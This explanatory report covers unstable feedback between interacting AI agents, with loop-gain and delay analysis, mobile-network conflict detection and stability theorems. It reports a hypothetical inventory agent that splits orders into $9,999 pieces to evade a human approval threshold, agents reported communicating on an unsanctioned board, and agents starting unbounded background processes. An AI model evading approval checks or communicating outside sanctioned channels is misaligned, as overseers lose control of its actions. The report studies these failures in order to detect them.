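# Unstable feedback between interacting AI agents in orchestrated systems

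## How agents in one system come to react to each other

Unstable feedback between AI agents is a fault that can arise when several AI models act on the same system. Each model's actions change what the others observe, and their responses change what the first model observes, which creates a feedback loop. Many loops settle quickly, but others swing back and forth, push some quantity to its limit or never end. This can happen even when every model works correctly by itself.

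In a hypothetical data centre, a large language model decides every hour how many servers a service may use. To keep 80 percent of them busy, it counts the busy servers and divides by 0.8 to get the new budget. A small, fast program assigns jobs to the servers every second. If the jobs always need 800 servers, the model sets the budget at 1,000 and leaves it there.

Now suppose the fast program runs second copies of jobs on idle servers, so that users get whichever copy finishes first, and this keeps 90 percent of any budget busy. The planner finds 900 of the 1,000 servers busy and raises the budget to 1,125. An hour later it raises the budget to 1,266, and after six hours the budget has passed 2,000, even though demand has not changed. If the fast program instead turns jobs away to keep 30 percent of its servers free, the budget falls by an eighth every hour.

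The problem occurs without a bug in either program because the planner treats the number of busy servers as a measure of demand. With these fast programs, that number mostly reflects the planner's own last decision.

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes the same pattern in telecommunications, where one controller uses more resources to raise throughput while another withdraws resources to save energy. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) produced this kind of conflict on a test mobile network, where one program raised its quota of radio capacity while another lowered the cap on total capacity.

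In this report, an agent is a program, often built on a language model, that repeatedly observes, decides and acts. Some agents, including both of Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's, are rule-based controllers, which only apply fixed rules. The orchestrator is the component that controls which agents run, in what order, and which of their messages or actions take effect. The shared state consists of the quantities that more than one agent reads or changes, such as a budget, a price or a stock level. Agents can affect each other through the shared state without exchanging messages.

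Even a single agent runs in a loop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes how the harness, the software around the model, builds an input from the agent's memory and latest observations, the model picks an action, and the harness feeds the outcome into the next input. On this account, the model can correct itself only through what the harness feeds back. Once a second agent acts on the same state, part of that feedback results from the second agent's actions.

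### Planning horizon, action period and loop delay

People use "time horizon" for three quantities that need separate names. The planning horizon is how far ahead an agent looks when it chooses an action. The action period is the time between an agent's consecutive actions. The loop delay is the time from an action until its effect appears in the observations used for the next decision.

Suppose an online shop has one agent that buys stock and another that sets prices. Both have a planning horizon of one week, over which they try to earn as much as possible. The buying agent places an order every Monday, while the pricing agent revises its prices every ten minutes, or about a thousand times between orders. A delivery takes three days to reach the shelf, but a new price affects sales within the hour. These differences in frequency and delay matter more to how the agents interact than their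 shared planning horizon does.

With language models, the period and the delay can both vary. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats calls to a model as aperiodic sampling, meaning that the model observes the system at irregular intervals. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that reasoning and tool use introduce delay into the loop, though it leaves the case of several interacting agents to future work. The delay can also be longer than the time between actions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang estimated that their controllers, which acted every 5 seconds, could observe an action's effect only after about 7 seconds. With such a delay, a controller acts again before it can observe the effect of its last action.

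### Feedback that damps and feedback that amplifies

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input and either amplifies or dampens its behaviour. Among agents, the cycle often runs through the environment. One agent's action changes the environment and the other agents' behaviour, and both changes affect what the first agent does later.

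The simplest mathematical version needs one number. Let *e*ₙ be the distance of some shared quantity from its resting value after *n* trips round the loop, and suppose that each trip multiplies this distance by *k*:

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *k* · *e*ₙ, and therefore *e*ₙ = *k*ⁿ · *e*₀.

The size of *k*, ignoring its sign, is the loop gain. It is the factor by which a small change grows or shrinks in one trip around the loop. A disturbance of 100 units develops as follows.

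| *k* | Distance after 0, 1, 2 and 3 trips | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | dies out on one side |
| −0.5 | 100, −50, 25, −12.5 | swings and dies out |
| 1.25 | 100, 125, 156, 195 | runs away in one direction |
| −1.25 | 100, −125, 156, −195 | swings ever wider |

With a negative *k*, as in the last row, the loop pushes against every deviation, but it can still be unstable. If each push overshoots by more than the original error, the deviation grows each time.

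A gain below 1 doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the data centre, the fast program that fills 90 percent of its servers gives *k* = 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which is above 1, so the loop runs away. The cautious program gives *k* = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, so the loop settles, but at a budget of zero.

Delay can make an agent overcorrect. Suppose the buying agent checks the shelf every morning instead of every Monday, and orders whatever is missing without counting the goods already on their way. If the shelf is 100 items short on Monday, the agent orders 100 items on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, because the first delivery doesn't arrive until Thursday. Ignoring ordinary sales, the shop ends up with 200 items too many. The pricing agent finds a full shelf and cuts its prices, sales jump, the shelf empties, and the buying agent starts ordering again.

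### What can go wrong

An oscillation is a swing around some value, and many oscillations fade by themselves. A limit cycle is an oscillation that sustains itself without further outside disturbance. It can appear when small swings grow but something stops large ones from growing further. In the shop, stock might swing more and more widely until it alternates between a full warehouse and an empty shelf, then keep repeating that cycle as long as both agents run.

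The data-centre budget runs to a limit, climbing until no servers are left. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2011 case in which two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

In a livelock, agents keep acting on each other's output without making progress. For example, a reviewing agent asks for a shorter text, a writing agent cuts it, and the reviewing agent then asks for the missing detail. No quantity has to reach an extreme, and the damage is the money spent on model calls.

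Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, study a related failure, the "infinite agentic loop", in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents with no effective stopping condition. They scanned 6,549 code repositories and confirmed 68 such failures in 47 projects. This is not a count of livelocks between agents, because their definition also covers a single agent that repeatedly calls a tool and leaves out exchanges whose lack of progress shows only in the meaning of the messages. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports conversational loops that used up resources among agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. Those agents also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

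Such feedback differs from an error that one agent passes on to the next. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how well it could answer factual questions about the original articles. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. These errors travel in only one direction, since the eighth version has no effect on how the model produced the first. Someone who checked every handover could catch the errors where they enter. The same check would find nothing in the data centre, because every count is accurate and every budget follows correctly from the count before it.

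### Destabilising dynamics

Hammond and colleagues use the term "destabilising dynamics" for the risk that systems which adapt to one another produce dangerous feedback loops and unpredictable behaviour. Game theorists usually study where a group of agents would settle and whether that outcome is desirable. Hammond and colleagues instead study the path the group takes. They treat the group as a dynamical system, which is a set of equations for how variables change over time. If the agents' strategies are fixed, the variables are their actions and the state of the environment. If the agents learn while they run, their strategies are also variables, and settings such as the learning rate help determine whether the group settles.

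A language-model agent with frozen weights seems to fall between these cases. Its parameters don't change, but its memory and input grow with every exchange, so it can answer the same request differently an hour later.

Feedback loops are only one entry on their list, and several others show that a guarantee that holds for one agent can fail when agents interact. Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards which action to take, provably reaches an optimal strategy under modest conditions when one agent uses it alone, but several agents with partly conflicting interests can cycle and never converge. Similar failures can occur when automatic bidders take part in second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. These auctions are designed to make honest bidding the best strategy, yet the bidders' reactions to each other can be unstable, and their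 bids can fail to converge to what the goods are worth to them.

The list also includes chaos, where tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths. It includes phase transitions too, where a small change in a setting or the arrival of a new agent abruptly changes how the whole group behaves.

It is less clear how far this carries over to deployed agents. Hammond and colleagues say that most of the work they draw on concerns small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms, and that to their knowledge nobody had seen chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. The theory therefore shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in practice.

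Hammond and colleagues single out speed as a factor that worsens instability. In the stock market's flash crash of 2010, trading programs acted much faster than the people overseeing them could respond, and the researchers expect more instability as more agents act quickly. Mixing fast and slow agents offers no obvious protection. The researchers cite mathematical models in which a mostly slow system with a few fast elements shifts dramatically, but they caution that it is not always clear how well such models fit real cases.

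### Three speeds of control in a mobile network

Mobile networks are a recurring example in this report because their engineers have already sorted control by speed. A radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. It includes the antennas, the base stations and the software that runs them. The open radio access network, or O-RAN, splits this part into components with published interfaces, so an operator can combine equipment and control software from different vendors. *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), a specification produced by the industry's O-RAN Alliance and published by the European standards body ETSI, distinguishes three kinds of control loop.

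| Control loop | Typical time | Program | Information it uses | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time | above 1 second | rApp | network-wide and historical data | long-term optimisation, policies for the faster programs |
| Near-real-time | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | xApp | recent measurements from base stations, policies from rApps | managing radio resources |
| Real-time | below 10 milliseconds | schedulers in the base station; dApps as a proposal | radio data on the spot | sharing out radio resources from moment to moment |

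The time boundaries in the table are approximate. ETSI calls them typical and says they depend on the use. For the near-real-time loop, it gives only a lower figure, in the order of 10 milliseconds. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the data that O-RAN programs use, gives the upper figure of 1 second.

An rApp mostly provides guidance. It can send policies to the near-real-time controller, where xApps combine them with fresh measurements and issue commands to the base stations. A dApp would run on or next to the base station's processing units, so it could use data that can't be sent elsewhere in time. Mayhoub and colleagues describe dApps as an emerging idea from the research literature, and ETSI's list of terms defines rApps and xApps but not dApps.

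These loops run simultaneously, and whether they interact depends on the use case. The tiers classify programs by how fast their loops run, not by how far ahead they plan, and speeds can vary widely within a tier. An rApp that acts every five seconds and one that acts once a night both count as non-real-time. Programs in the same tier can also conflict, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's two controllers did, since both were rApps.

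Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* that independently developed rApps and xApps may act on the same network resources and so take conflicting actions. A program that learns also faces what they call non-stationarity, in which the network's rules appear to change whenever another program changes its behaviour. The program cannot easily discover the cause because, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe, O-RAN gives separately deployed applications no channel for learning each other's objectives.

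## Finding the feedback loops before deployment

The data-centre loop is easy to find once someone writes down that the planner sets the budget from the number of busy servers and that the budget changes that number. But one team may know the first fact and another team the second. Business units tend to automate their own work independently, although that work is connected, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute.

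### Drawing the map

A map of the connections brings these facts together. It takes four steps.

1. List every quantity that more than one agent reads or changes. Include measurements, such as the number of busy servers, as well as settings, such as the budget.
2. For each agent, record which quantities it reads, which it changes, its action period, and how long each change takes to appear in what the agents read.
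3. Draw an arrow from each quantity to the agents that read it, and from each agent to the quantities it changes. Then add arrows for effects outside the software. A price affects sales, for example, and sales affect stock.
4. Start at each quantity and follow the arrows. Any path that leads back to its start is a feedback loop.

Links between agents that run outside the software are easy to forget. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent predicts a 300 percent surge in demand for retro game consoles. A second agent orders huge quantities on the assumption that prices will stay the same, while a third raises prices by 250 percent. Customers stop buying just as the deliveries arrive. The ordering and pricing agents never exchange messages and are linked only through the customers.

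Reid and colleagues describe this as a costly mistake but not yet a loop, because nothing feeds back into the forecast. If the forecasting agent also reads sales figures, a loop forms. Poor sales lower the forecast, the pricing agent cuts prices in response, sales recover, and the forecast rises again.

It helps to mark each arrow plus if an increase in the first quantity raises the second, and minus if it lowers it. A loop with an even number of minuses, or none, amplifies a change, and a loop with an odd number counteracts it. Whether the loop is stable also depends on its loop gain and delay, but comparing the total delay along the path with the action periods already shows where an agent could overcorrect, as the shop's buying agent did.

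Software can draw part of the map automatically. The scanner that Hou and colleagues used to find endless agent loops builds a graph from an agent's source code, with 12 kinds of nodes and 10 kinds of arrows. It marks feedback wherever the code loops back, calls itself, re-enters an agent or retries after an error. It can't detect a path that runs through a warehouse or a customer, because that path isn't in the code.

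### An inventory agent against a cash-flow agent

Reid and colleagues give another hypothetical example that makes a good exercise in mapping. A retailer uses one agent to manage inventory and another to manage cash flow. The inventory agent tries to maximise the fill rate, meaning that products should be available when customers order them. The cash-flow agent tries to minimise the money tied up in unsold stock. They escalate as follows:

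1. Product X sometimes sells out, so the inventory agent orders enough to keep three months of stock in reserve.
2. The cash-flow agent finds too much money in slow-moving stock and starts delaying purchase orders.
3. The inventory agent detects the delays and marks every order "critical" to force immediate processing.
4. The cash-flow agent requires the chief financial officer to approve any order above $10,000.
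5. The inventory agent splits large orders into several orders of $9,999 each.

The shared quantities look like this on the map:

| Shared quantity | What changes it | What reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each order | inventory agent | cash-flow agent, approval rule |
| Waiting time of an order | cash-flow agent | inventory agent |
| "Critical" label | inventory agent | order processing |
| Approval threshold | cash-flow agent | inventory agent |
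| Stock of Product X | deliveries, customers | both agents, one as availability and the other as money tied up |

Reid and colleagues give no action periods or delays, so a real team would have to measure them. For example, if deliveries take weeks and the cash-flow agent acts daily, it can tighten the rules many times before the first restriction affects the warehouse.

Each agent has its own self-correcting loop. When Product X sells out, the inventory agent orders more until the shortages stop. When too much money is tied up in stock, the cash-flow agent holds orders back until the stock has sold.

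Running both agents creates another loop. When the cash-flow agent tightens its restrictions, the inventory agent works around them. The workarounds let more orders through, which puts more money into stock, so the cash-flow agent tightens the restrictions again. Every arrow on this path is a plus, so the loop amplifies. Neither team would find it by examining only its own agent, because half of the path lies in the other team's agent.

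Order splitting also changes the map. Suppose the inventory agent wants to buy $29,997 of goods, which would need the chief financial officer's approval under the new rule. The agent instead places three orders of $9,999, none of which needs approval. The threshold still limits the size of each order but no longer limits the total, so the arrow from the threshold to the stock has almost disappeared. Someone who had listed only "order size" would conclude that the rule was working. The size of each order and the total amount ordered therefore need separate entries.

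Reid and colleagues describe the outcome as a loss for the company even though both agents technically meet their targets. The orders are too small for bulk discounts. When the delays succeed, products run out unpredictably, and when the "critical" orders get through, the warehouse has too much stock. Each measure of success hides part of this damage:

| Damage | Effect on the fill rate | Effect on money tied up in stock |
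|---|---|---|
| Lost bulk discounts | none | slight, through dearer stock |
| Products out of stock | worse | looks like an improvement |
| Too much stock | looks like an improvement | worse |

It isn't obvious how both agents in the example could keep meeting their targets, since shortages should lower the fill rate and excess stock should tie up more money. Perhaps the targets are loose, or monthly averages smooth out the swings. The lost discounts are a better illustration because they barely affect either measure. The company also needs to put profit on the map and make someone responsible for reading it. Reid and colleagues also suggest treating it as a warning sign when split orders and "critical" labels become more frequent while both agents' own figures stay stable.

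This example is invented, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that little data on real failures of agent systems existed when they wrote. The example also assumes a setting where mapping is easier, because a single organisation controls every agent and could in principle list all the connections.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

Mobile network operators face a harder version of the task because different vendors may supply the xApps that run side by side. The O-RAN Alliance's specifications distinguish three types of conflict between xApps, and *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) gives an example of each.

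In a direct conflict, two xApps change the same setting. For example, one assigns a phone to a cell just before the other assigns it to a different cell. Only the later assignment takes effect, and the first xApp may misjudge what its action achieved.

In an indirect conflict, two xApps change different settings that affect the same part of the network. For example, one tilts an antenna while the other changes a correction that makes a cell count as stronger or weaker when the network decides where to connect a phone. Both actions move the boundary at which phones switch between cells. Adamczyk and Kliks warn that this boundary can fluctuate heavily as the xApps react to each other, which makes the conflict a feedback loop.

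An implicit conflict is one whose cause is hard to observe. For instance, one xApp is designed to give a group of users the best possible service, while another is designed to reduce how often phones switch cells. They control different settings and have different goals, but they may still disrupt each other in ways no one anticipated.

The types of conflict differ in how much of the map operators know in advance. An operator can find a direct conflict by comparing the settings that each xApp changes. To anticipate an indirect conflict, the operator also needs to know which settings affect the same thing. Adamczyk and Kliks propose storing this knowledge as groups of related parameters, which operators could enter by hand, standards could define, or the system could learn while it runs. Implicit conflicts correspond to arrows missing from the map, and Adamczyk and Kliks's method looks for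 them only after performance has dropped. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024) describes an implicit conflict as a vague form of indirect conflict, which engineers can model as an ordinary one once they have detected it.

Two xApps that assign the same phone to different cells are in conflict, but they form a loop only if each checks the phone's cell and moves it back. If each assigns the phone only once, the later assignment stands. The O-RAN conflict types describe where actions collide, so a list of conflicts shows where to look for loops, but someone must still add to it what each program reads.

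Adamczyk and Kliks also distinguish horizontal conflicts, between programs at the same level, from vertical ones, between levels. A vertical conflict occurs, for example, when an xApp acts against a policy from the slower controller above it. Their framework covers horizontal conflicts but leaves vertical ones to the slower controller, and they don't work out how it should resolve them.

### Estimating conflicts from recorded behaviour

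A map can show that two programs affect the same quantity without showing how much the overlap matters. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that estimates how severe a conflict would be before an operator deploys the programs together.

PACIFISTA begins with a graph much like the map above, with arrows from each application to the settings it controls and from those settings to the performance measures they affect. If arrows from two applications meet at a setting, the applications are in direct conflict. If they meet only at a performance measure, such as the data rate, the conflict is indirect or implicit. The graph also records settings that constrain each other. For example, when one application switches off a base station, another can no longer adjust its transmission power.

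The framework then runs each application in a sandbox, an isolated test environment such as a network emulator. It records how often the application chooses each value of a setting and the resulting performance. It records these separately for different operating conditions, because two applications may conflict only when traffic is heavy.

To compare two applications, PACIFISTA uses their cumulative distributions. For a given quantity, *F*₁(*x*) is the share of the first application's recorded values that are at most *x*, and *F*₂(*x*) is the same share for the second. Brach del Prever and colleagues compute two distances:

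K-S = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

INT = √( (1/*L*) ∫ |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)| d*x* )

Here *L* is the range of the recorded values. The K-S distance is the largest gap between the two curves and works well for detecting a conflict. INT is based on the area between the curves and gives a better idea of the conflict's size. In the tests, one application had K-S distances of 0.98 and 1.00 from two others, which makes the conflicts look equally bad, but the INT distances were 0.49 and 0.81.

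In the experiments, the severity of a conflict is the average INT distance over the performance measures that matter to the operator. For one pair of applications, the distances were 0.29 for the amount of data waiting to be sent and 0.13 for the data rate, which gives a severity of 0.21. The operator sets a maximum severity. PACIFISTA goes through the applications in order of priority and rejects any whose conflict with an already accepted application exceeds that limit.

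Brach del Prever and colleagues tested this on Colosseum, a wireless network emulator, with one base station and six user devices. The pair with a severity of 0.21 reduced the data rate for mobile broadband by 16.4 percent. A pair with a severity of 0.59 reduced it by 31.8 percent, though elsewhere in the paper they also report a loss of about half for the same pair. A severity limit of 0.25 would have blocked only the second pair. The harm also depended on which traffic was measured. In the first pair, the application that gave less capacity to broadband gave 51 percent more to traffic that needs short delays, and that traffic's queue of waiting data shrank by 84 percent.

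In another experiment, one application ran for eight minutes while a different second one became active every two minutes. The more the two applications' settings differed, the more widely the allocated capacity swung. It swung because the two programs kept overwriting each other's values. Each chose a new allocation every quarter of a second, at random around a fixed average, and did not react to the network, so the result isn't quite evidence of unstable feedback. Such swings stay roughly as wide as the gap between the two averages, whereas swings in an unstable loop can grow.

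PACIFISTA could also miss a loop between two identical agents. Suppose the shop from the earlier example runs two copies of its buying agent. Both find 100 items missing and order 100, so together they order twice what the shop needs. In the sandbox, the two agents behave the same way, so every distance between them is zero. The graph would flag that they change the same quantity, but the severity would be zero, and PACIFISTA would accept both. The comparison measures how differently two agents behave when run separately, not how they respond to each other. Comparing agents in pairs also doesn't reveal a loop that forms only among three agents, although Brach del Prever and colleagues do allow an operator to profile several applications together as if they were one.

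A later paper, *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026), identifies another gap in PACIFISTA, which estimates how far the applications' actions would differ but not how the network's performance would change as a result. The paper also states that PACIFISTA profiles each new application only once but repeats the conflict checks at every new deployment.

A single profile is a problem for agents that learn, because their behaviour can drift away from the recorded distribution. A language-model agent's behaviour can also drift as its memory grows or when someone edits its instructions. Belter and Głąbowski warn that a change in context can invalidate the assumptions behind an earlier evaluation of a decision. As a partial remedy, Brach del Prever and colleagues propose making a new profile when many observed values fall outside the expected distribution. They did not test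 how well a profile holds up as an agent changes.

Agents that join a running system pose a more basic problem because they have no profile yet. If an orchestrator creates an agent for a single task, the task may end before anyone can profile the agent. Slow agents are also hard to profile. Brach del Prever and colleagues collected at least 3,000 samples per application for each type of traffic. If every sample had to be a new decision, an agent that acts once an hour would need 125 days to produce 3,000, unless the sandbox could run faster than real time.

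### Notations for drawing agent systems

A team also needs to draw the map in a notation that everyone reads the same way. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) propose Agentology, a graphical notation they developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS.

Agentology has two types of diagram. Structure diagrams show the agents, with different symbols for deterministic programs, probabilistic programs and humans. The type of line between agents shows whether they pass on information, communicate in both directions or coordinate by changing their environment. The last type is useful for the loops in this report because it can represent two agents that affect each other only through a stock level. Process diagrams show the order of events, with dashed arrows for feedback that reinforces or inhibits an earlier process.

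One of their examples shows how much a single connection can matter. Language models train on text from the web and produce text that ends up there. If humans correct the errors in that text, its quality can remain stable. Without this correction, errors enter the next round of training, and Darius and colleagues expect both the web and the models to deteriorate.

Agentology adopts a rule of thumb from an older classification of emergent behaviour: a mixture of reinforcing and inhibiting feedback usually leads to stability, while only one kind leads to instability. This rule is unreliable for orchestrated agent systems. A thermostat, for example, has only inhibiting feedback, yet it usually settles. Agentology also has no dedicated symbols for action periods, delays or loop gain, though a user could describe them next to the arrows.

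Darius and colleagues applied the Agentology notation to illustrative examples and to two scenarios they constructed, one about a smart electricity grid and one about social welfare. The welfare scenario draws on real cases of automated decision-making, but its system of interacting agents is a projection into the future. These exercises show that the notation can represent feedback loops, but not that engineers who use it on a system already in operation would find loops they had missed. Darius and colleagues say that Agentology has "a syntax but not semantics", meaning it has rules for drawing diagrams but no formal interpretation from which someone could calculate how a system will behave.

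*Describing Agentic AI Systems with C4* (2026) adapts C4, an established method for drawing software at several levels of detail, and demonstrates it on three systems from industry projects, including one that estimates resale prices. The notation is meant to make agent systems easier to review, but the paper leaves to future work a clear way to show different patterns of interaction, such as central orchestration.

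### Connections missing from the map

A map can include only the connections that someone knows about. PACIFISTA relies on developers to list the settings their applications control, and an incomplete list produces an incomplete graph. Agents can also create connections after deployment, as the cash-flow agent did when it introduced the approval threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. A map of the declared connections would have shown no arrows between those agents.

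A missing arrow on the map is therefore an assumption that the team still has to check. Logs of what each agent reads and changes can reveal connections that nobody declared. Inside the software, the team can also block every read or change that isn't on the map, which prevents undeclared connections as long as the block works. The team can't block connections that run through customers, markets or hardware, and may discover an undeclared one only when a quantity changes and the change can't be traced to any agent on the map.

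## Predicting whether a loop will settle

A map shows where the feedback loops are. A loop's gain, sign and delay determine whether a disturbance in it dies out. The pricing programs that drove the price of a biology textbook to almost $24 million in 2011 are a good first example to calculate, because someone recorded their prices as they rose.

### The booksellers' price spiral

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a colleague found two new copies of an out-of-print book, *The Making of a Fly*, on Amazon for well over a million dollars each. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out both sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

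One full round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Three rounds multiplied it by 2.04, so the price doubled roughly every three days.

The prices Eisen recorded closely match those calculated from the two rules. When he first recorded the prices, the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91. Starting from that price, the rules give $3,536,674 for bordeebook's copy two rounds later, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. After eight more rounds, the rules give about $23.7 million, the price's peak on 18 April.

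The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Under the same rules, returning to the peak would take 51 rounds, or about seven weeks. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April. The old multipliers would have taken bordeebook's price straight from $217 to $275, so one of the sellers had probably changed something, but evidently not enough to stop the price from rising.

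Each rule makes some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a markup.

A smaller markup wouldn't have produced a sensible price either, because neither rule ties the price to a cost or to what buyers will pay. With a markup of 0.1 percent, the price would have fallen towards zero, as the data-centre budget does with the cautious program. If bordeebook had instead charged $20 plus half of profnath's price, its price would have settled at about $40, because each round would have halved any deviation from that value. The multipliers determine whether the price settles, and together with the fixed $20 they determine the level.

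### Two agents that respond at the same time

The booksellers took turns. Other agents act simultaneously, each responding to the other's previous action. Let *x* be the distance of the first agent's quantity from its resting value, and *y* the same for the second agent. In the simplest case, their next values are

*x*′ = *a* · *y* and *y*′ = *b* · *x*.

After a second step, *x*″ = *a* · *y*′ = *a* · *b* · *x*, and *y* is likewise multiplied by *a* · *b*. The deviations therefore shrink only if the absolute value of *a* · *b* is below 1.

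Suppose the shop's buying and pricing agents both act once a week. Let *x* be the percentage by which the order exceeds its usual size, and *y* the percentage by which the price exceeds its usual level. The pricing agent cuts the price by 0.5% for every 1% of extra stock on order, so *b* = −0.5.

The buying agent could respond to a low price in two ways. If it expects a low price to bring more sales, it might order 2.4 percent more for every percent of the price cut. Then *a* = −2.4 and *a* · *b* = 1.2. If it treats a low price as a sign of weak demand, it might order 2.4 percent less, so that *a* = 2.4 and *a* · *b* = −1.2. An order that is accidentally 10 percent too large has these effects:

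| Week | Order, if *a* · *b* = 1.2 | Price | Order, if *a* · *b* = −1.2 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10% | 0 | +10% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −5% | 0 | −5% |
| 2 | +12% | 0 | −12% | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −6% | 0 | +6% |
| 4 | +14.4% | 0 | +14.4% | 0 |

The zeros appear because the disturbance passes back and forth between the agents. With a positive product, each oversized order is larger than the previous one, until the shop runs out of money or space. With a negative product, the orders alternate between too large and too small by growing amounts, which may end in a limit cycle because the agent can't order a negative amount. After four weeks, the order is 14.4 percent too large in both cases, so someone who checked only every four weeks couldn't tell them apart.

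If the buying agent responded with 1.6 percent instead of 2.4, the product would be 0.8 or −0.8, and both versions would settle. The shop could get the same result by weakening the pricing agent's response instead. But neither agent's team can check the condition alone, because each knows only one of *a* and *b*. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* names this as an obstacle to extending its results beyond one agent, because different agents may control the quantities stability depends on, which makes stability hard to certify without a central view.

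### The small-gain theorem

Real agents rarely multiply their input by a fixed number. A more general calculation uses the largest factor by which an agent can amplify any input. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, define this gain, γ, by the condition

‖output‖ ≤ γ · ‖input‖ + β.

The double bars stand for the overall size of a signal up to any chosen time, and β is a fixed allowance that doesn't grow with the input. The small-gain theorem states that if two systems with gains γ₁ and γ₂ feed each other, the loop is stable whenever

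γ₁ · γ₂ < 1.

Stable here means that the signals in the loop can exceed the outside disturbances by at most a fixed factor and a fixed amount.

The proof is short. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the inputs of the two systems, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the disturbances that reach them from outside. Each input combines an outside disturbance with the other system's output. Leaving out the β terms, this gives

‖*u*₁‖ ≤ ‖*e*₁‖ + γ₂‖*u*₂‖ and ‖*u*₂‖ ≤ ‖*e*₂‖ + γ₁‖*u*₁‖.

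Inserting the second line into the first gives

(1 − γ₁γ₂) · ‖*u*₁‖ ≤ ‖*e*₁‖ + γ₂‖*e*₂‖.

If γ₁γ₂ is below 1, the bracket is positive, so dividing by it gives an upper limit on *u*₁. Doll and Shames wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The last inequality also shows why running a loop close to the limit is unwise. If the product of the gains is 0.5, the loop can at most double a disturbance in *e*₁. At 0.95, the loop is still stable but can amplify the disturbance up to 20 times.

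The theorem holds for feedback of either sign and for any fixed delay, since delaying a signal doesn't make it larger. This makes the theorem useful when a team knows little about the agents except how strongly they can react.

However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails the test may still be stable. Suppose one agent responds to a deviation *x* by asking for −2*x*, and another moves only 30 percent of the way towards the requested value at each step. The gains are 2 and 1, so the test fails. But the next deviation is 0.7*x* + 0.3 · (−2*x*) = 0.1*x*, and the loop settles almost at once. If the first agent asked for +2*x* instead, the next deviation would be 1.3*x*, and the deviation would keep growing. The test can't distinguish these cases because it ignores the sign of the response.

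*Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis* (Ponomarev, 2026) combines the small-gain theorem with a second test that takes timing into account. The combined test applies to linear systems, in which doubling an input doubles the output. At each frequency, the loop only has to pass one of the two tests. Either the gains are small enough, or the parts shift the timing of an oscillation by less than half a cycle in total. One of the paper's examples is stable under a condition that requires high gain.

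For larger systems, Ponomarev multiplies the gains of parts in a chain and adds the gains of parallel parts, which gives an upper limit on the gain of the whole system. The rule for parallel parts covers the two identical buying agents that PACIFISTA would miss. If one agent forms a loop with a gain of 0.7, two copies side by side can have a gain of 1.4, so a loop that passed the test with one agent fails it with two.

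### Adding delay

The small-gain theorem doesn't apply to the shop's shelf. If one item too many arrives every day, the stock grows forever, so the shelf has no finite gain. The same is true of bank balances and unfinished jobs in a queue.

For such quantities there is an exact result for a simple form of correction:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t*−*d*).

Here *x* is the distance from the target, and *k* is the share of the observed deviation that the agent tries to correct at each step. The delay *d* is zero if each correction takes effect before the agent's next decision, and rises by one for every further decision made in the meantime. The deviation dies out if and only if

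0 < *k* < 2 · cos(*d*π / (2*d*+1)).

The result goes back to a 1976 population biology paper, Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations*. Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* states it in this form. The largest safe correction falls from 2 without delay to 1 for *d* = 1, 0.618 for *d* = 2 and 0.285 for *d* = 5. For long delays it is close to π/(2*d*+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the limit.

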